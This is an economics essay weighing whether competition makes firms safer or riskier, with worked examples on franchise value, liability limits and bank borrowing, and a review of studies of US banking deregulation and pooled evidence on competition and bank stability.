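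In the versions of the model that Hörner concentrates on, customers leave after one bad result, so careful firms that are unlucky also go out of business. Switching costs can undermine the threat of losing customers, since a customer who is still 99.9 percent sure of a supplier won't go to much trouble to replace it.

Chen and Hua (2017) model firms that invest in product safety partly to protect their reputations and partly because the law makes them pay for some of the harm their products cause. In their model, adding competitors reduces what a firm gains from a good reputation, so a firm with too many rivals may care less about keeping one. Adding a second supplier may therefore improve safety more than adding a tenth.

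### Comparison, selection and slack

Rivals also make poor performance easier to recognize. If a country has one railway company and it has an accident every year, people may think accidents are unavoidable. That is harder to believe when other companies run similar trains without accidents.

Regulators, insurers and courts can compare firms' safety even if customers don't, so the comparison can also protect third parties. But it helps little if every firm neglects the same precaution, or if accidents are so rare that careful and careless firms both have clean records for decades.

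Competition may also remove careless firms from the market. In Hörner's model, careless firms disappoint customers more often, so a growing share of the surviving firms are careful. This works only if carelessness costs a firm money. If customers can't judge safety and the law doesn't make firms pay for accidents, careful firms have higher costs and may close first. When the victims aren't customers, customers have no reason to leave even if they know about the danger, so competition can drive out careful firms unless regulators or courts step in.

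A protected firm can also become inefficient because it survives even when managers run it badly. Dam and Sengupta cite evidence that small American banks were especially inefficient in states where branching limits protected them most. Akins and colleagues suggest that competition could make banks more efficient and better able to respond in a crisis.

Competition pushes a firm to run well even if its customers can't judge safety. A factory that loses money whenever a machine breaks down has a reason to maintain the machine. That maintenance may also protect the neighbors if it prevents leaks. But a firm under pressure will also look for savings in precautions that benefit only other people, and the slack it cuts from its budget may have paid for a spare crew or an extra inspection.

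### When customers want the unsafe product

Customers sometimes prefer the firm that harms third parties. Most American states that test cars' exhaust emissions leave the testing to private firms. Drivers want their cars to pass, while other people breathe most of the pollution. Bennett et al. (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

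Customers' threat to leave worked as Hörner describes, but it rewarded firms for illegal leniency. Bennett et al. argue that this is especially likely when firms can't compete freely on price, much as regulated airlines competed by adding flights. They also cite theoretical work in which a monopoly produces less corruption than two competing firms.

A study of carmakers, described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, also found that fiercer competition went with more cheating. Volkswagen had installed devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the car ran, so the researchers used more reliable emissions data than those tests could provide. They measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by how many similar models a buyer could choose instead. Buyers could have switched to another carmaker, but the extra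 pollution gave them little reason to.

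## The case that it depends on where profits come from and who pays for failure

Under the no-gambling condition, a firm avoids a risk when the extra profit from taking it is smaller than the future profits the firm expects to lose. According to the third view, the prospect of losing future profits makes a firm careful only if a disaster would end those profits, the firm could earn them without taking the risk, and the people in charge care about them. Even then, the firm is protecting what it owns, which may be worth far less than the harm it can do.

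The firm in the earlier example, which earns 10 a year, refuses a gamble that adds 4 to this year's profit because a 5 percent chance of ruin would cost it 4.5 on average. Small changes to this example can reverse the firm's decision.

### When a disaster leaves the profits intact

Hellmann and colleagues assume that failure always ends a bank's rents. In practice a firm may keep them, because the government rescues it or because its customers have no other supplier. The condition then becomes

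extra profit from gambling ≤ chance of disaster × chance that the disaster ends the rents × discounted franchise value.

If a disaster would end the firm's rents only half the time, its expected loss falls from 4.5 to 2.25 and it takes the gamble. Any chance above one in nine of keeping the rents after a disaster is enough for it to do so. This is a problem for the franchise-value hypothesis, because the lack of rivals that gives a firm its rents can also keep customers from leaving after a disaster.

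Share prices give some idea of what misconduct costs a firm. If its market value falls by more than it has to pay in fines and compensation, investors probably expect it to lose future business too. Economists call the extra fall a reputational loss. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) measured it in Britain between 2001 and 2011, when the authorities announced a case only after investigating and setting the penalty. The loss averaged nearly nine times the fine, but it appeared only when a firm had harmed its customers or investors. When the victims were outsiders, such as people harmed by money laundering, the share price did not react.

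Pollution follows the same pattern. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that firms that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the study with newer data and again found no significant reputational loss on average. So when a firm harms outsiders, most of the threat to its profits must come from the law. But a catastrophe is much more serious than a typical pollution violation, and a government might well close a firm whose accident killed thousands of people.

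### When the harm is larger than the firm

Even if the law makes a firm liable for all the harm it does, a court can't collect more than the firm has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this limit affects safety. A party is "judgment proof" if it can't pay everything it owes. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid an accident that would cost $100,000 than one that would cost $30,000.

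Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs a plant that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $1 million. A precaution costing $800,000 a year would halve the chance of an accident, preventing an average of $50 million of harm a year. But it would save the firm only $500,000 a year on average, so the firm doesn't take it.

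In Shavell's model, a party with very few assets takes no care, and above that level it takes more care the more it owns. Future rents should have the same effect as other assets, as long as the owners lose them when the firm can't pay. If rents raised the firm's value to $10 billion, halving the chance of an accident would save it $5 million a year, so it would spend the $800,000.

That benefits the people living near the plant, but the richer firm would still refuse a precaution costing $6 million, even though this would also prevent $50 million of harm. Only a firm worth $100 billion would have as much to lose as everyone else. A rich company can also put the plant in a subsidiary that owns very little, and then the parent's wealth makes the plant safer only if courts hold the parent liable.

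The firm worth $1 billion also has too strong an incentive to run the plant at all. It gains if the plant earns more than $1 million a year after other costs, even though outsiders bear the other $99 million of expected harm. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

So far the firm has been liable for any accident it causes, a rule called strict liability. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take the care the law requires. If the law required the $800,000 precaution, taking it would eliminate the firm's entire $1 million expected liability instead of half, so even the firm worth $1 billion would comply. But the court has to know which precautions to require, and victims bear the cost of the accidents that still happen.

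Governments can also make firms buy liability insurance. Shavell finds that this works well if insurers can see how careful a firm is and charge it accordingly. If they can't, the firm may take even less care than before, because it no longer has its own assets at risk.

Another option is to let only firms with enough assets do dangerous work. This would keep out some firms that could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst case. Shavell (2005) also raises this drawback in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Protecting a firm's rents has a similar effect, since it gives the firm more to lose and keeps others out, but customers pay for it through higher prices.

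### When the profits come from the risk

Sometimes a firm is profitable because it takes a risk. Suppose a firm earns 10 a year by accepting a 5 percent annual chance of ruin, and would earn only 2 a year if it operated safely. Its accounts look like those of a safe firm that earns 10. But the business would be worth about 69 if it kept taking the risk, and only 20 if it became safe.

The franchise value in the no-gambling condition is the value a prudent firm would stand to lose, here 18 instead of 90. Taking the risk for one year adds 8 to the firm's profit and costs it 0.9 in expected future profits, so it takes the risk. It still has some reason to avoid other dangers that could end its profits. But high profits don't make a firm avoid the risk that produces them. The same problem arises in a race that only the fastest firm can win.

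### When profits pay for a larger gamble

Even profits from a safe business can lead to more risk. In the earlier examples, the size of the gamble was fixed. In *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking*, Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2019) let the bank choose how much to gamble, and found that a more profitable bank can borrow more to gamble with.

Suppose two banks each use $100 of insured deposits to lend to customers they know well. One earns $11 from this core business and the other $15. Neither can expand this lending, because it depends on knowing the customers, but both can borrow more to buy securities. Ignoring interest, safe securities earn 1 percent. Risky securities earn 6 percent nineteen times in twenty and otherwise become worthless, for an average return of 0.7 percent.

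The new lenders take collateral, so they get paid before the depositors. The owners could strip the bank and keep a tenth of the value of its assets, so the lenders fund it only as long as the owners expect to make at least that much by running it properly.

| | Less profitable bank | More profitable bank |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from core business | $11 | $15 |
| Smallest risky investment that beats a safe one of the same size | $11.70 | $16 |
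| Largest risky investment that lenders will fund | $10.75 | $99 |
| What the bank buys | Safe securities | Risky securities |

If the less profitable bank bought $10.75 of risky securities and they became worthless, it could still repay everyone out of its core profit. Its owners would bear the whole loss, so they prefer the safe securities, which earn more on average.

If the same thing happened to the more profitable bank, the new lenders would take $99 of the $115 that its core business brought in. That would leave $16 for depositors who are owed $100, and the deposit insurer would pay the other $84. The owners would lose only their $15 of core profit. They make $19.90 on average by gambling, compared with at most $15.60 from safe securities.

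Keeley's effect remains, because the more profitable bank needs a larger gamble before the risk is worth taking. But its owners have only about a third more to lose, while it can gamble about nine times as much. Martynova and colleagues suggest that weak competition could make banks riskier in this way by raising profits from their core business.

The owners' capital has the same effect as core profit in this model, because it also lets the bank borrow more. Limiting how much a bank can borrow for each dollar of capital does reduce risk-taking. If a regulator kept the more profitable bank's securities below $16, the bank would choose safe ones. Care in the core business doesn't guarantee care elsewhere, because lenders rely on that business, which gives a bank that plans to gamble an extra reason to keep it healthy.

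Martynova and colleagues wanted to explain why some very profitable firms did so badly in the 2008 financial crisis. The Swiss bank UBS had been earning more than 30 percent a year on the capital in its wealth-management business. Within two years, UBS built a large portfolio of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. It lost over $50 billion in 2008 and needed a rescue. The insurer AIG, one of three American companies with the highest credit rating, lost over $100 billion after it began selling similar contracts on securities backed by loans and other assets.

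Martynova and colleagues also looked at American and European banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Banks that had been more profitable in the late 1990s tended to lose more of their shareholders' money between the end of 2007 and the end of 2009, and the pattern was stronger among those that had grown quickly before the crisis. The researchers measured profits years before the losses, which makes it less likely that the banks were profitable only because they were already taking these risks. But this simple comparison doesn't account for other differences between the banks, and the researchers present it as an illustration, not a formal test.

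The borrowing channel also requires a gamble that a firm can enlarge with borrowed money. It worked for securities in the 2000s because credit was easy to get and the market was huge. It matters much less for a risk like skipped maintenance at a single factory.

### When managers expect to leave

Managers may care less about a firm's distant future than its owners do. Suppose the manager of the firm that earns 10 a year receives a fixed share of each year's profit and expects to leave in three years. The firm's profits over those years are worth about 24 today, so a 5 percent chance of losing them is an expected loss of 1.2. The manager gains by taking a gamble that carries this risk and adds 4 to this year's profit, although the owners would refuse it.

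Corbae and Levine (2019), in *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry*, built a model of American banks in which managers are slightly less patient than shareholders. Making them equally patient reduced risk-taking by only 3 percent when the number of banks stayed the same, while a strict limit on borrowing reduced it by 18 percent. The effect of patience is small partly because they assumed only a small difference to begin with. In data from 1987 to 1995, they found that banks with more institutional shareholders, which may push managers to think further ahead, tended to take less risk, though they don't claim that the shareholders caused this.

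### What the three views disagree about

"It depends" can explain any result after the fact. The third view is useful only if its supporters can say in advance which conditions hold in an industry. Several questions of fact separate the three views:

- How much future profit does competition take away, and do firms respond by taking more risk, as the franchise-value hypothesis predicts?
- Does competition also make borrowers safer or help customers leave dangerous firms, and do these benefits outweigh the effect of lower profits, as supporters of the competition-stability view expect?
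- What do the owners actually lose after a disaster, and how much of the harm falls on people who can't make them pay?
- Where did the profits come from, and can the firm use them to borrow for a much larger gamble?
- Do the people making the decisions expect to be there when the losses arrive?

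## Whether American banks took more risk when deregulation cut their profits

The franchise-value hypothesis explains what happened to American banks only if deregulation reduced the profits they could expect and they responded by taking more risk. States opened their markets at different times, which gave researchers a natural experiment, meaning a change that alters competition for some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to their risk. Four of the five main studies of the period support the hypothesis. The fifth found that loan losses fell by about half after one of the reforms.

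### Keeley's evidence from share prices

Keeley studied 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, using Tobin's q as a proxy for franchise value. Tobin's q is a firm's market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets. Replacement cost is hard to establish for a bank, so researchers usually divide by the book value of its assets instead.

Suppose a bank's accounts show $100 million of assets, $94 million of deposits and other debts, and $6 million of capital. If its shares are worth $9 million, the whole bank is worth $103 million (94 + 9) and its q is 1.03 (103 / 100). Investors are paying $3 million for something that isn't in the accounts, which Keeley took to be mainly the charter.

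Keeley concluded that competition had lowered q and that banks with a lower q were closer to failure. These banks had less capital relative to their assets at market prices. They also paid more interest on large certificates of deposit, whose holders had reason to care about risk because the deposits exceeded the insurance limit.

The result for uninsured deposits is the more convincing of the two. The share price is part of both q and the market value of a bank's capital, so they tend to move together even if the bank changes nothing. If the shares in the example rise from $9 million to $12 million, q goes from 1.03 to 1.06 and capital from 8.7 to 11.3 percent of assets. The interest on uninsured deposits, by contrast, depends on what a different group of investors thinks of the bank.

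Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, explains other problems with Tobin's q. A bank's market value includes the value of being able to leave losses with the deposit insurer. This is worth most to a bank that takes big risks, so a reckless bank with a poor franchise can still have a high q, which would hide the effect Keeley was looking for. But a bank also loses market value when its borrowers stop paying, so a low q may be the result of bad loans rather than their cause. Gan notes that later studies like Keeley's had mixed results, some of which changed with the years they covered.

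### Texas thrifts in a property crash

Gan studied savings and loans, or thrifts, in Texas and measured their franchise value by their 1984 return on assets instead of q. Mortgage lending was local, so Gan could measure competition by the number of thrifts in each town.

Among the 187 thrifts in urban areas, those with more rivals earned less. Gan's estimates imply that a thrift with one local rival had a return on assets about 0.7 percentage points lower than a thrift with none, a large difference when the average return was 0.22 percent. The thrifts without local rivals were mostly small, so their higher profits probably didn't come from being large and efficient. Still, the number of local thrifts and the other factors Gan considered explained only about 6 percent of the variation in urban thrifts' profits.

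Gan tested whether lower franchise value led to more risk by looking at what thrifts did when the Texas property market collapsed. Oil prices crashed in 1986, and a federal tax law that year made real estate less attractive to investors. By the end of 1987, house prices in Houston were more than 30 percent below their 1984 level. The property collapse wiped out the thrifts' current profits, so they had only their expected future profits left to protect.

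As in Marcus's model, thrifts with good prospects should then have played safe to survive, while those with poor prospects gambled, so the difference in risk between the two groups should have grown. Gan tested for this change because some errors in measuring franchise value distort the comparison equally before and after the crash, and so cancel out. Texas also gave thrifts unusual freedom to gamble. State law let them invest in almost anything, and supervisors didn't examine most of them between 1983 and 1985.

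Gan treated direct investment in property development and the use of brokered deposits as signs of gambling. Brokers collect these deposits from savers around the country and place them in large bundles, often with thrifts that pay high interest.

| Average share of assets | Texas, 1984 | Texas, 1987 | Rest of US, 1984 | Rest of US, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct property investment | 0.96% | 2.28% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
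| Brokered deposits | 3.96% | 7.68% | 1.40% | 1.14% |

The property investments were riskier than their size suggests. A thrift might put only $1,000 into a partnership with a developer and then lend the partnership the money for the land and construction.

Urban thrifts with a higher predicted franchise value were less likely to increase their property investments, and the difference in risk grew during the crash, as the hypothesis predicts. The results for brokered deposits were weaker. Gan found no such pattern among rural thrifts, but the crash seems to have had little effect on them.

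Some of Gan's other results fit the hypothesis less well. Franchise value had no clear relationship with risk apart from the change during the crash. It also didn't predict which thrifts failed, perhaps because regulators let insolvent ones stay open. Among the 14 thrifts with more than $1 billion in assets, those with higher franchise value seemed to take more risk, but this result depends on the five that failed.

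Location may also explain part of the pattern. Towns with many thrifts tended to be densely populated, and developers had overbuilt mainly in the cities. Thrifts there may have had more chances to gamble on property as well as less to lose. Gan used local population and income to predict thrifts' profits, which works only if population and income affected risk solely through profits.

### Fewer bad loans after branching reform

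Jayaratne and Strahan (1998) found in *Entry Restrictions, Industry Evolution, and Dynamic Efficiency* that loan losses fell sharply after states let banks open branches statewide. This seems to contradict Keeley, since the reform exposed banks to more competition.

In their earlier article on the same reforms, Jayaratne and Strahan compared states between 1978 and 1992, allowing for the national business cycle and for lasting differences between states. They estimated that banks would have written off 1.2 percent of their loans in a typical year if every state had kept its limits on branching and on out-of-state banks, and 0.6 percent if every state had allowed statewide branching. By their estimates, statewide branching would also have lowered the average interest rate on loans from 11.5 to 11.1 percent.

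Loan losses fell relative to the comparison group in 31 of the 33 states examined. In Pennsylvania, for instance, write-offs rose by about 0.3 percentage points after the state's 1982 reform, compared with about 0.7 points in the comparison states. Letting in out-of-state banks appeared to reduce write-offs further, to 0.4 percent, but that effect was no longer statistically significant once Jayaratne and Strahan accounted for each state's economic ups and downs.

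Citing Keeley, they wrote that competition had probably led banks to take more risk, if anything, because easier entry reduced their franchise value. They found that banks had not moved away from credit cards and commercial loans, which are both risky. Their explanation was that well-run banks, which were better at choosing and monitoring borrowers, had taken business from badly run ones.

To check this, they ranked the banks in each state by profitability just before the reform and followed the most profitable ones, which together held about half of the state's bank assets. Over the next six years, their share of assets rose from 51.3 to 59.8 percent. In the six years before the reform, the equivalent group had gained less than 2 percentage points.

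This shift looks too small to explain the whole improvement. Moving 8.5 percent of lending from less profitable to more profitable banks would cut average losses by 0.6 percentage points only if the less profitable banks had been losing about 7 points more on their loans each year. But profitability only roughly indicates which banks lend well, so the shift towards good lenders may have been larger. Jayaratne and Strahan also couldn't rule out that managers worked harder because they feared a takeover.

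Their results are a weak test of the franchise-value hypothesis, because the reform doesn't seem to have reduced average profits. Banks passed most of their cost savings on to borrowers, but costs still fell by more than revenue, so profits may have risen slightly.

### Giving each bank its own exposure to rivals

Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, compared banks in the same state and the same year, because a comparison between states can mislead if something else, such as a local recession, affects both a state's banks and its decision to deregulate. They used the dates on which each state opened to banks from each of the other states. California, for example, let in banks from Arizona, Oregon and four other states in 1987, from Idaho in 1988, and from Nevada and New Mexico in 1989.

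They assumed that banks find it cheaper to expand nearby, so that when California opened to Arizona, banks in southern California faced more new competition than those in the north. For each local bank that a holding company owned, they calculated

exposure = sum of 1 / ln(miles to the capital of each state whose banks may enter),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A bank 350 miles from Phoenix gets 0.171 from the opening to Arizona, and one 750 miles away gets 0.151. Jiang and colleagues then averaged the exposure of each holding company's banks, giving more weight to the larger ones.

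Their sample had 446 holding companies and 2,634 yearly observations from 1987 to 1995. They measured risk by how much a bank's share price varied from day to day and by its shares' average loss on the worst 5 percent of trading days (tail risk). They estimated that both measures would rise by about 50 percent if a bank went from low exposure (the 25th percentile) to high exposure (the 75th). Its annual profit would fall by half a percent of its assets, a large drop for a business that often earns about 1 percent.

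They also report that franchise value fell by 44 percent. The direction of this result is more informative than its size, which is hard to take literally. They measure franchise value as the ratio of the market value of a bank's assets to their book value, as in Keeley's q. A typical bank's debts equal more than 90 percent of its assets, so its shares would be worthless long before this ratio fell by 44 percent.

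Jiang and colleagues found that banks facing more competition got more of their income from activities other than lending, such as trading and underwriting, and lent more often to companies that were new to them. In the published version, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023) add that competition led banks to lend to riskier firms.

Risk also increased among banks that made no acquisitions, so the increase probably didn't come from banks' own expansion. But Jiang and colleagues found no significant relationship between risk and two older measures of competition, the date a state first opened to out-of-state banks and the concentration of its banking market. They think this is because these measures can't separate competition from everything else happening in a state.

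Jiang and colleagues used share prices because banks can manipulate their accounts and bad loans can take years to appear in them. But competition that destroys a bank's franchise can make its shares more volatile even if it makes the same loans. Suppose a bank has loans worth $100 million, debts of $92 million and a franchise worth $8 million, so its shares are worth $16 million. If the loans lose 1 percent of their value, the shares lose about 6 percent. If competition has destroyed the franchise, the shares are worth only $8 million, and the same loss on the loans cuts their value by more than 12 percent.

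The researchers also used a model that estimates how much the value of a bank's assets varies, allowing for its debts. On that measure, risk rose by 85 percent. But the model relies on the bank's share price, so the effect of risky loans is hard to separate from that of uncertainty about future profits.

The 50 percent figure also involves some extrapolation. The estimates compare banks in the same state and year, where exposure varies mainly with distance. But the difference between low and high exposure comes from the whole sample, including states that opened at very different times.

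### New rivals and new places to expand

When two states let each other's banks enter, banks in both states face new competitors but also gain a new market. Bisetti, Karolyi and Lewellen (2019), in *Deregulation, Market Structure, and the Demise of Old-School Banking*, separated these effects by counting, for each state and year, the other states whose banks could enter it and the other states its own banks could enter.

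Some states opened their borders to out-of-state banks without waiting for other states to do the same, so the number of states whose banks could enter a state often differed from the number its own banks could enter. In 1991 Colorado let in banks from the whole country, but its own banks could enter only five other states. Most of the rest stayed closed to Colorado banks until the Riegle-Neal Act took effect in 1995.

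Using data from 1984 to 2000, Bisetti and colleagues found that banks' profits fell when banks from more states could enter their market, and rose when they could enter more states themselves. Profits fell because banks had to pay depositors higher interest, which is how competition reduces profits in the model of Hellmann and colleagues. Banks' interest income relative to their assets didn't change, so Boyd and de Nicoló's argument that competition makes borrowers safer by making loans cheaper probably explains little here. Loans did become cheaper after the branching reforms that Jayaratne and Strahan studied, so the argument may apply better to those reforms.

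To study risk, Bisetti and colleagues counted the states whose banks could enter a given state and subtracted the states that its own banks could enter. Each one-state increase in this difference was associated with a 2.2 percent increase in the variability of a bank's return on equity. Loan write-offs also rose, by about 1.7 percent of their average level.

Yet banks were no more likely to fail, though they were more likely to be bought by another bank. Bisetti and colleagues suggest that owners sold weak banks before they could fail. If so, a wave of mergers may have kept the extra risk from causing failures.

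Using the net number makes the results for risk harder to interpret than those for profits. A high net number can mean that a state's banks have many new rivals or few places to expand. Banks with few places to expand are more exposed to the local economy, so their profits may vary more even if they don't choose riskier loans. Jiang and colleagues found that risk rose even among banks that made no acquisitions, which suggests that competition played a part, and not only differences in expansion.

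States may also have timed their reforms to suit their banks. Bisetti and colleagues checked for this by looking at the changes that the Riegle-Neal Act imposed, but they report the results for interest margins, not risk.

### How much of the conflict remains

Bisetti and colleagues say their findings resolve the conflict in earlier research. Many older studies treat a state as deregulated from the year it passed its first law on interstate banking. Bisetti and colleagues find that deregulation dated this way is associated with higher profits, which they attribute to new opportunities to expand. They measure entry by outside banks separately and find that it is associated with lower profits. This could explain why some earlier studies of interstate banking found that deregulation didn't hurt profits.

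The study by Bisetti and colleagues doesn't explain the large fall in loan losses after branching reform. It covers banking across state lines, while Jayaratne and Strahan's strongest results are about branching within a state. Branching reform also combined entry with expansion, because a bank could open branches in the next county and that county's banks could open branches near it.

Nor is the conflict simply a matter of using share prices or loan losses to measure risk. Jiang and colleagues found more risk in share prices, but Bisetti and colleagues found it in loan losses too. A more important difference may be that Jayaratne and Strahan looked at all the loans in a state together, while the later studies followed individual banks over time. Total losses can fall even if every bank becomes riskier, as in this invented example:

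| | Share of loans before | Loss rate before | Share of loans after | Loss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run bank | 50% | 0.4% | 80% | 0.5% |
| Badly run bank | 50% | 2.0% | 20% | 2.2% |
| Whole state | 100% | 1.2% | 100% | 0.84% |

None of the five studies followed both changes through a single reform, so this explanation isn't certain. But it would reconcile Keeley's account of how banks respond to losing future profits with Jayaratne and Strahan's finding that branching reform reduced loan losses.

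The franchise-value hypothesis is about how individual firms behave, so the studies of individual banks are the better test of it. They mostly support it, as does some nineteenth-century evidence that Bisetti and colleagues cite. A government deciding whether to let in new competitors also has to consider which firms will grow, because if customers move to better-run firms, the industry can become safer even while each firm takes more risk.

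## What other bank studies and pooled results show

The American reforms of the 1970s to 1990s brought in new rivals, but they also let banks expand and merge, so it is hard to tell which change affected risk. A nineteenth-century rule offers a cleaner comparison because it made new banks harder to open but did not apply to existing banks.

### Towns just above and below 6,000 people

Federal banking laws that Congress passed during the Civil War required the founders of a national bank to put in a minimum amount of their own money. The minimum was $100,000 in a town with more than 6,000 people, twice the minimum in a town just below that size. The government updated the population figures only every ten years, after each census.

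Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, studied what happened after the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890 in towns that had started below the population threshold. If the new census counted 6,100 people in a town, anyone opening a national bank there needed twice as much capital as before, whereas in a town of 5,900 the requirement stayed the same. The two towns would otherwise be much alike.

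They estimated the effect by fitting one line to the results for towns below 6,000 people and another to the results for towns above, then measuring the gap between the lines at the threshold. Larger towns may differ from smaller ones in many ways, but those differences should grow gradually with population rather than jump at 6,000.

The period also suits the question because each bank had a single office, so it competed only with banks nearby. There was no deposit insurance and no central bank, so bankers had little reason to expect the government to cover their losses. Liberty Street Economics' *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019), the researchers' summary of the project, describes a data set of more than 110,000 yearly balance sheets from over 7,000 national banks.

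| Over the ten years after a census | Effect of the higher entry barrier | Average for all towns |
|---|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.21 to 0.26 fewer | 0.21 |
| Growth in existing banks' loans | 12 to 14 percentage points lower | 27% |
| Existing banks' capital as a share of assets | About 3 percentage points higher | 29% |
| Existing banks that failed | 7 to 9 percentage points fewer | 4% |

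Existing banks that were better protected from new rivals lent less and failed less often, as the franchise-value hypothesis predicts. They also seem to have had more capital, though that result is only marginally significant. The size of the effect on failures is uncertain. The estimate is larger than the average failure rate, which is possible only if banks just below the threshold failed much more often than average. In an earlier draft with the same title, Carlson, Correia and Luck (2018) put the effect at about 5 percentage points.

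The result also shows that competition can make banks riskier even when deposits are uninsured. Depositors who stood to lose their savings had a strong reason to watch their bank, but apparently they couldn't watch it closely enough to cancel out the effect.

Whether the banks were protecting their future profits is less clear. The effect on lending was at least as large in towns where no new bank opened, and the draft reports that protected banks slowed their lending as soon as the census came out. Carlson and colleagues infer that banks in less protected towns were lending more to deter potential rivals. A bank that expands quickly for this reason may end up with worse loans even if its owners never think about what they would lose by failing. But protected banks were less likely to close voluntarily in hard times, which suggests their owners expected good profits later.

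Protection left others worse off. According to the draft, counties whose towns had crossed the threshold produced $15 to $18 less farm output per person ten years later; the average was about $60.

Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023) checked the study in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*, which they updated in 2024. They reproduced all the results except for a small discrepancy in one table, and most of the findings held up when they changed the method. Some did not:

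- When they dropped the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end, the effect on loan growth fell to between 7 and 9 points and was no longer statistically significant.
- When they accounted for growth in local manufacturing and farming, the effect on entry fell to between 0.13 and 0.19 banks and was at best weakly significant in most versions. This was partly because the method then used far fewer towns.
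- When they plotted only towns of 5,000 to 7,000 people and fitted curves instead of straight lines, the jump in entry at the threshold changed direction. Curves fitted to so few towns can swing widely near the threshold, so this is weaker evidence than the other two checks.

Calef and colleagues reproduced the result for bank failures exactly but didn't try it with other towns or controls.

### Branch banks in the 1920s and 1930s

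Carlson had earlier found that competition could make a banking system safer. In *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability*, Carlson and Mitchener (2005) set out to explain why states that allowed banks to open branches had fewer bank failures during the Great Depression, even though some studies of individual banks found that those with branches were more likely to fail.

Carlson and Mitchener argue that branches brought competition to places that had little, which forced weak banks out. The system became stronger even though the banks with branches were not necessarily safer themselves. Carlson and Mitchener found that competition had a larger effect than the often-cited benefit of branches, which is that a bank with many offices depends less on any one town.

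The same shift towards better banks may explain why loan losses fell after the later branching reforms, and it is compatible with the franchise-value hypothesis. A follow-up by Carlson and Mitchener is harder to reconcile with that hypothesis. According to a summary by Carlson, Correia and Luck, existing banks in the 1930s that faced a large, diversified new rival either left the market or became more efficient, which made them more likely to survive a severe shock.

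In the nineteenth century, banks faced competition from other single-office banks, and owners could try to keep them out by lending more. But in the 1930s, the competitors were branches of much larger banks, and a badly run local bank had little hope of keeping them out or outlasting them.

### An average close to zero

*Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Much Ado about Nothing?* (Zigraiova and Havranek, 2016) pooled 598 estimates from 31 studies. Some of the studies measured stability by bank failures, and others by bad loans or the Z-score, a measure of how far a bank is from insolvency. The studies also used several measures of competition.

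To compare them, Zigraiova and Havranek converted each estimate into a partial correlation, which shows how closely two things move together after accounting for other factors. It runs from −1 to 1, and here a positive number means that more competition goes with more stability. The formula is

partial correlation = t / √(t² + degrees of freedom),

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom are roughly the number of observations. If t is 2 and there are 400 degrees of freedom, the partial correlation is about 0.10. One benchmark for economics treats 0.07 as small and 0.33 as large.

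The estimates from the original studies averaged −0.001. In *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"*, Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2019) recorded the results of those studies again and added 762 estimates from 35 others. The average of all 1,360 estimates was also −0.001. It stayed between about −0.02 and 0.05 after they corrected for publication bias, which arises when some kinds of results are more likely to be published than others.

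The replication by Bandaranayake and colleagues gave less support to Zigraiova and Havranek's explanations of why studies disagree. It clearly supported only two of the pair's 13 findings about how a study's data and methods affect its result. One was that studies tend to report results more favorable to competition if they measure it with the H-statistic, which is based on how closely a bank's revenue follows its costs.

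Bandaranayake and colleagues conclude that competition has an "economically negligible" effect on stability. But a small partial correlation doesn't always mean a small effect. Suppose 2 percent of 500 banks facing little competition fail, compared with 4 percent of 500 banks facing a lot of competition. Competition has doubled the failure rate, yet the correlation between competition and survival is only about −0.06, because most banks in both groups survive.

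Even so, the average is far closer to zero than −0.06. Competition might have almost no effect anywhere, or it might increase risk in some markets and reduce it in others, as it does in the U-shaped model. Either could produce an average near zero, so researchers have to compare conditions in different markets to tell which is true.

### Why competition may do more harm in some countries

Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (2013), in *Bank competition and stability*, compared banks in 79 countries between 1994 and 2009. They measured each bank's market power by its Lerner index:

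Lerner index = (price − marginal cost) / price.

A bank that takes in $6 on every $100 of assets and would spend $5.25 to add another $100 has an index of 12.5 percent. The average across countries was 12.4 percent.

They measured stability by the Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets) / standard deviation of return on assets.

If a bank earns an average of 1 percent on its assets, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and has capital equal to 9 percent of its assets, its Z-score is (1 + 9) / 0.5 = 20. Its return would have to fall 20 standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital.

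Banks with more market power were safer on average, but the strength of the relationship varied greatly. In the baseline case, a one-standard-deviation drop in market power was associated with a 17 percent lower Z-score. In a simulated country with more generous deposit insurance and tighter limits on bank activities, the same drop was associated with a 37 percent lower Z-score.

Beck and colleagues offer an explanation for each condition that strengthened the relationship. Generous deposit insurance makes gambling more attractive to a bank that has lost its rents. Limits on banks' activities push them into the same lines of business, so they are more likely to get into trouble together and need a rescue.

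The relationship was also stronger in countries where lenders share information about borrowers. A business that defaults there will struggle to borrow from anyone else, so it has a reason to choose safe projects even when interest rates are high. Lower rates therefore reduce borrowers' risk-taking by less, and Boyd and de Nicoló's effect does less to offset the loss of franchise value.

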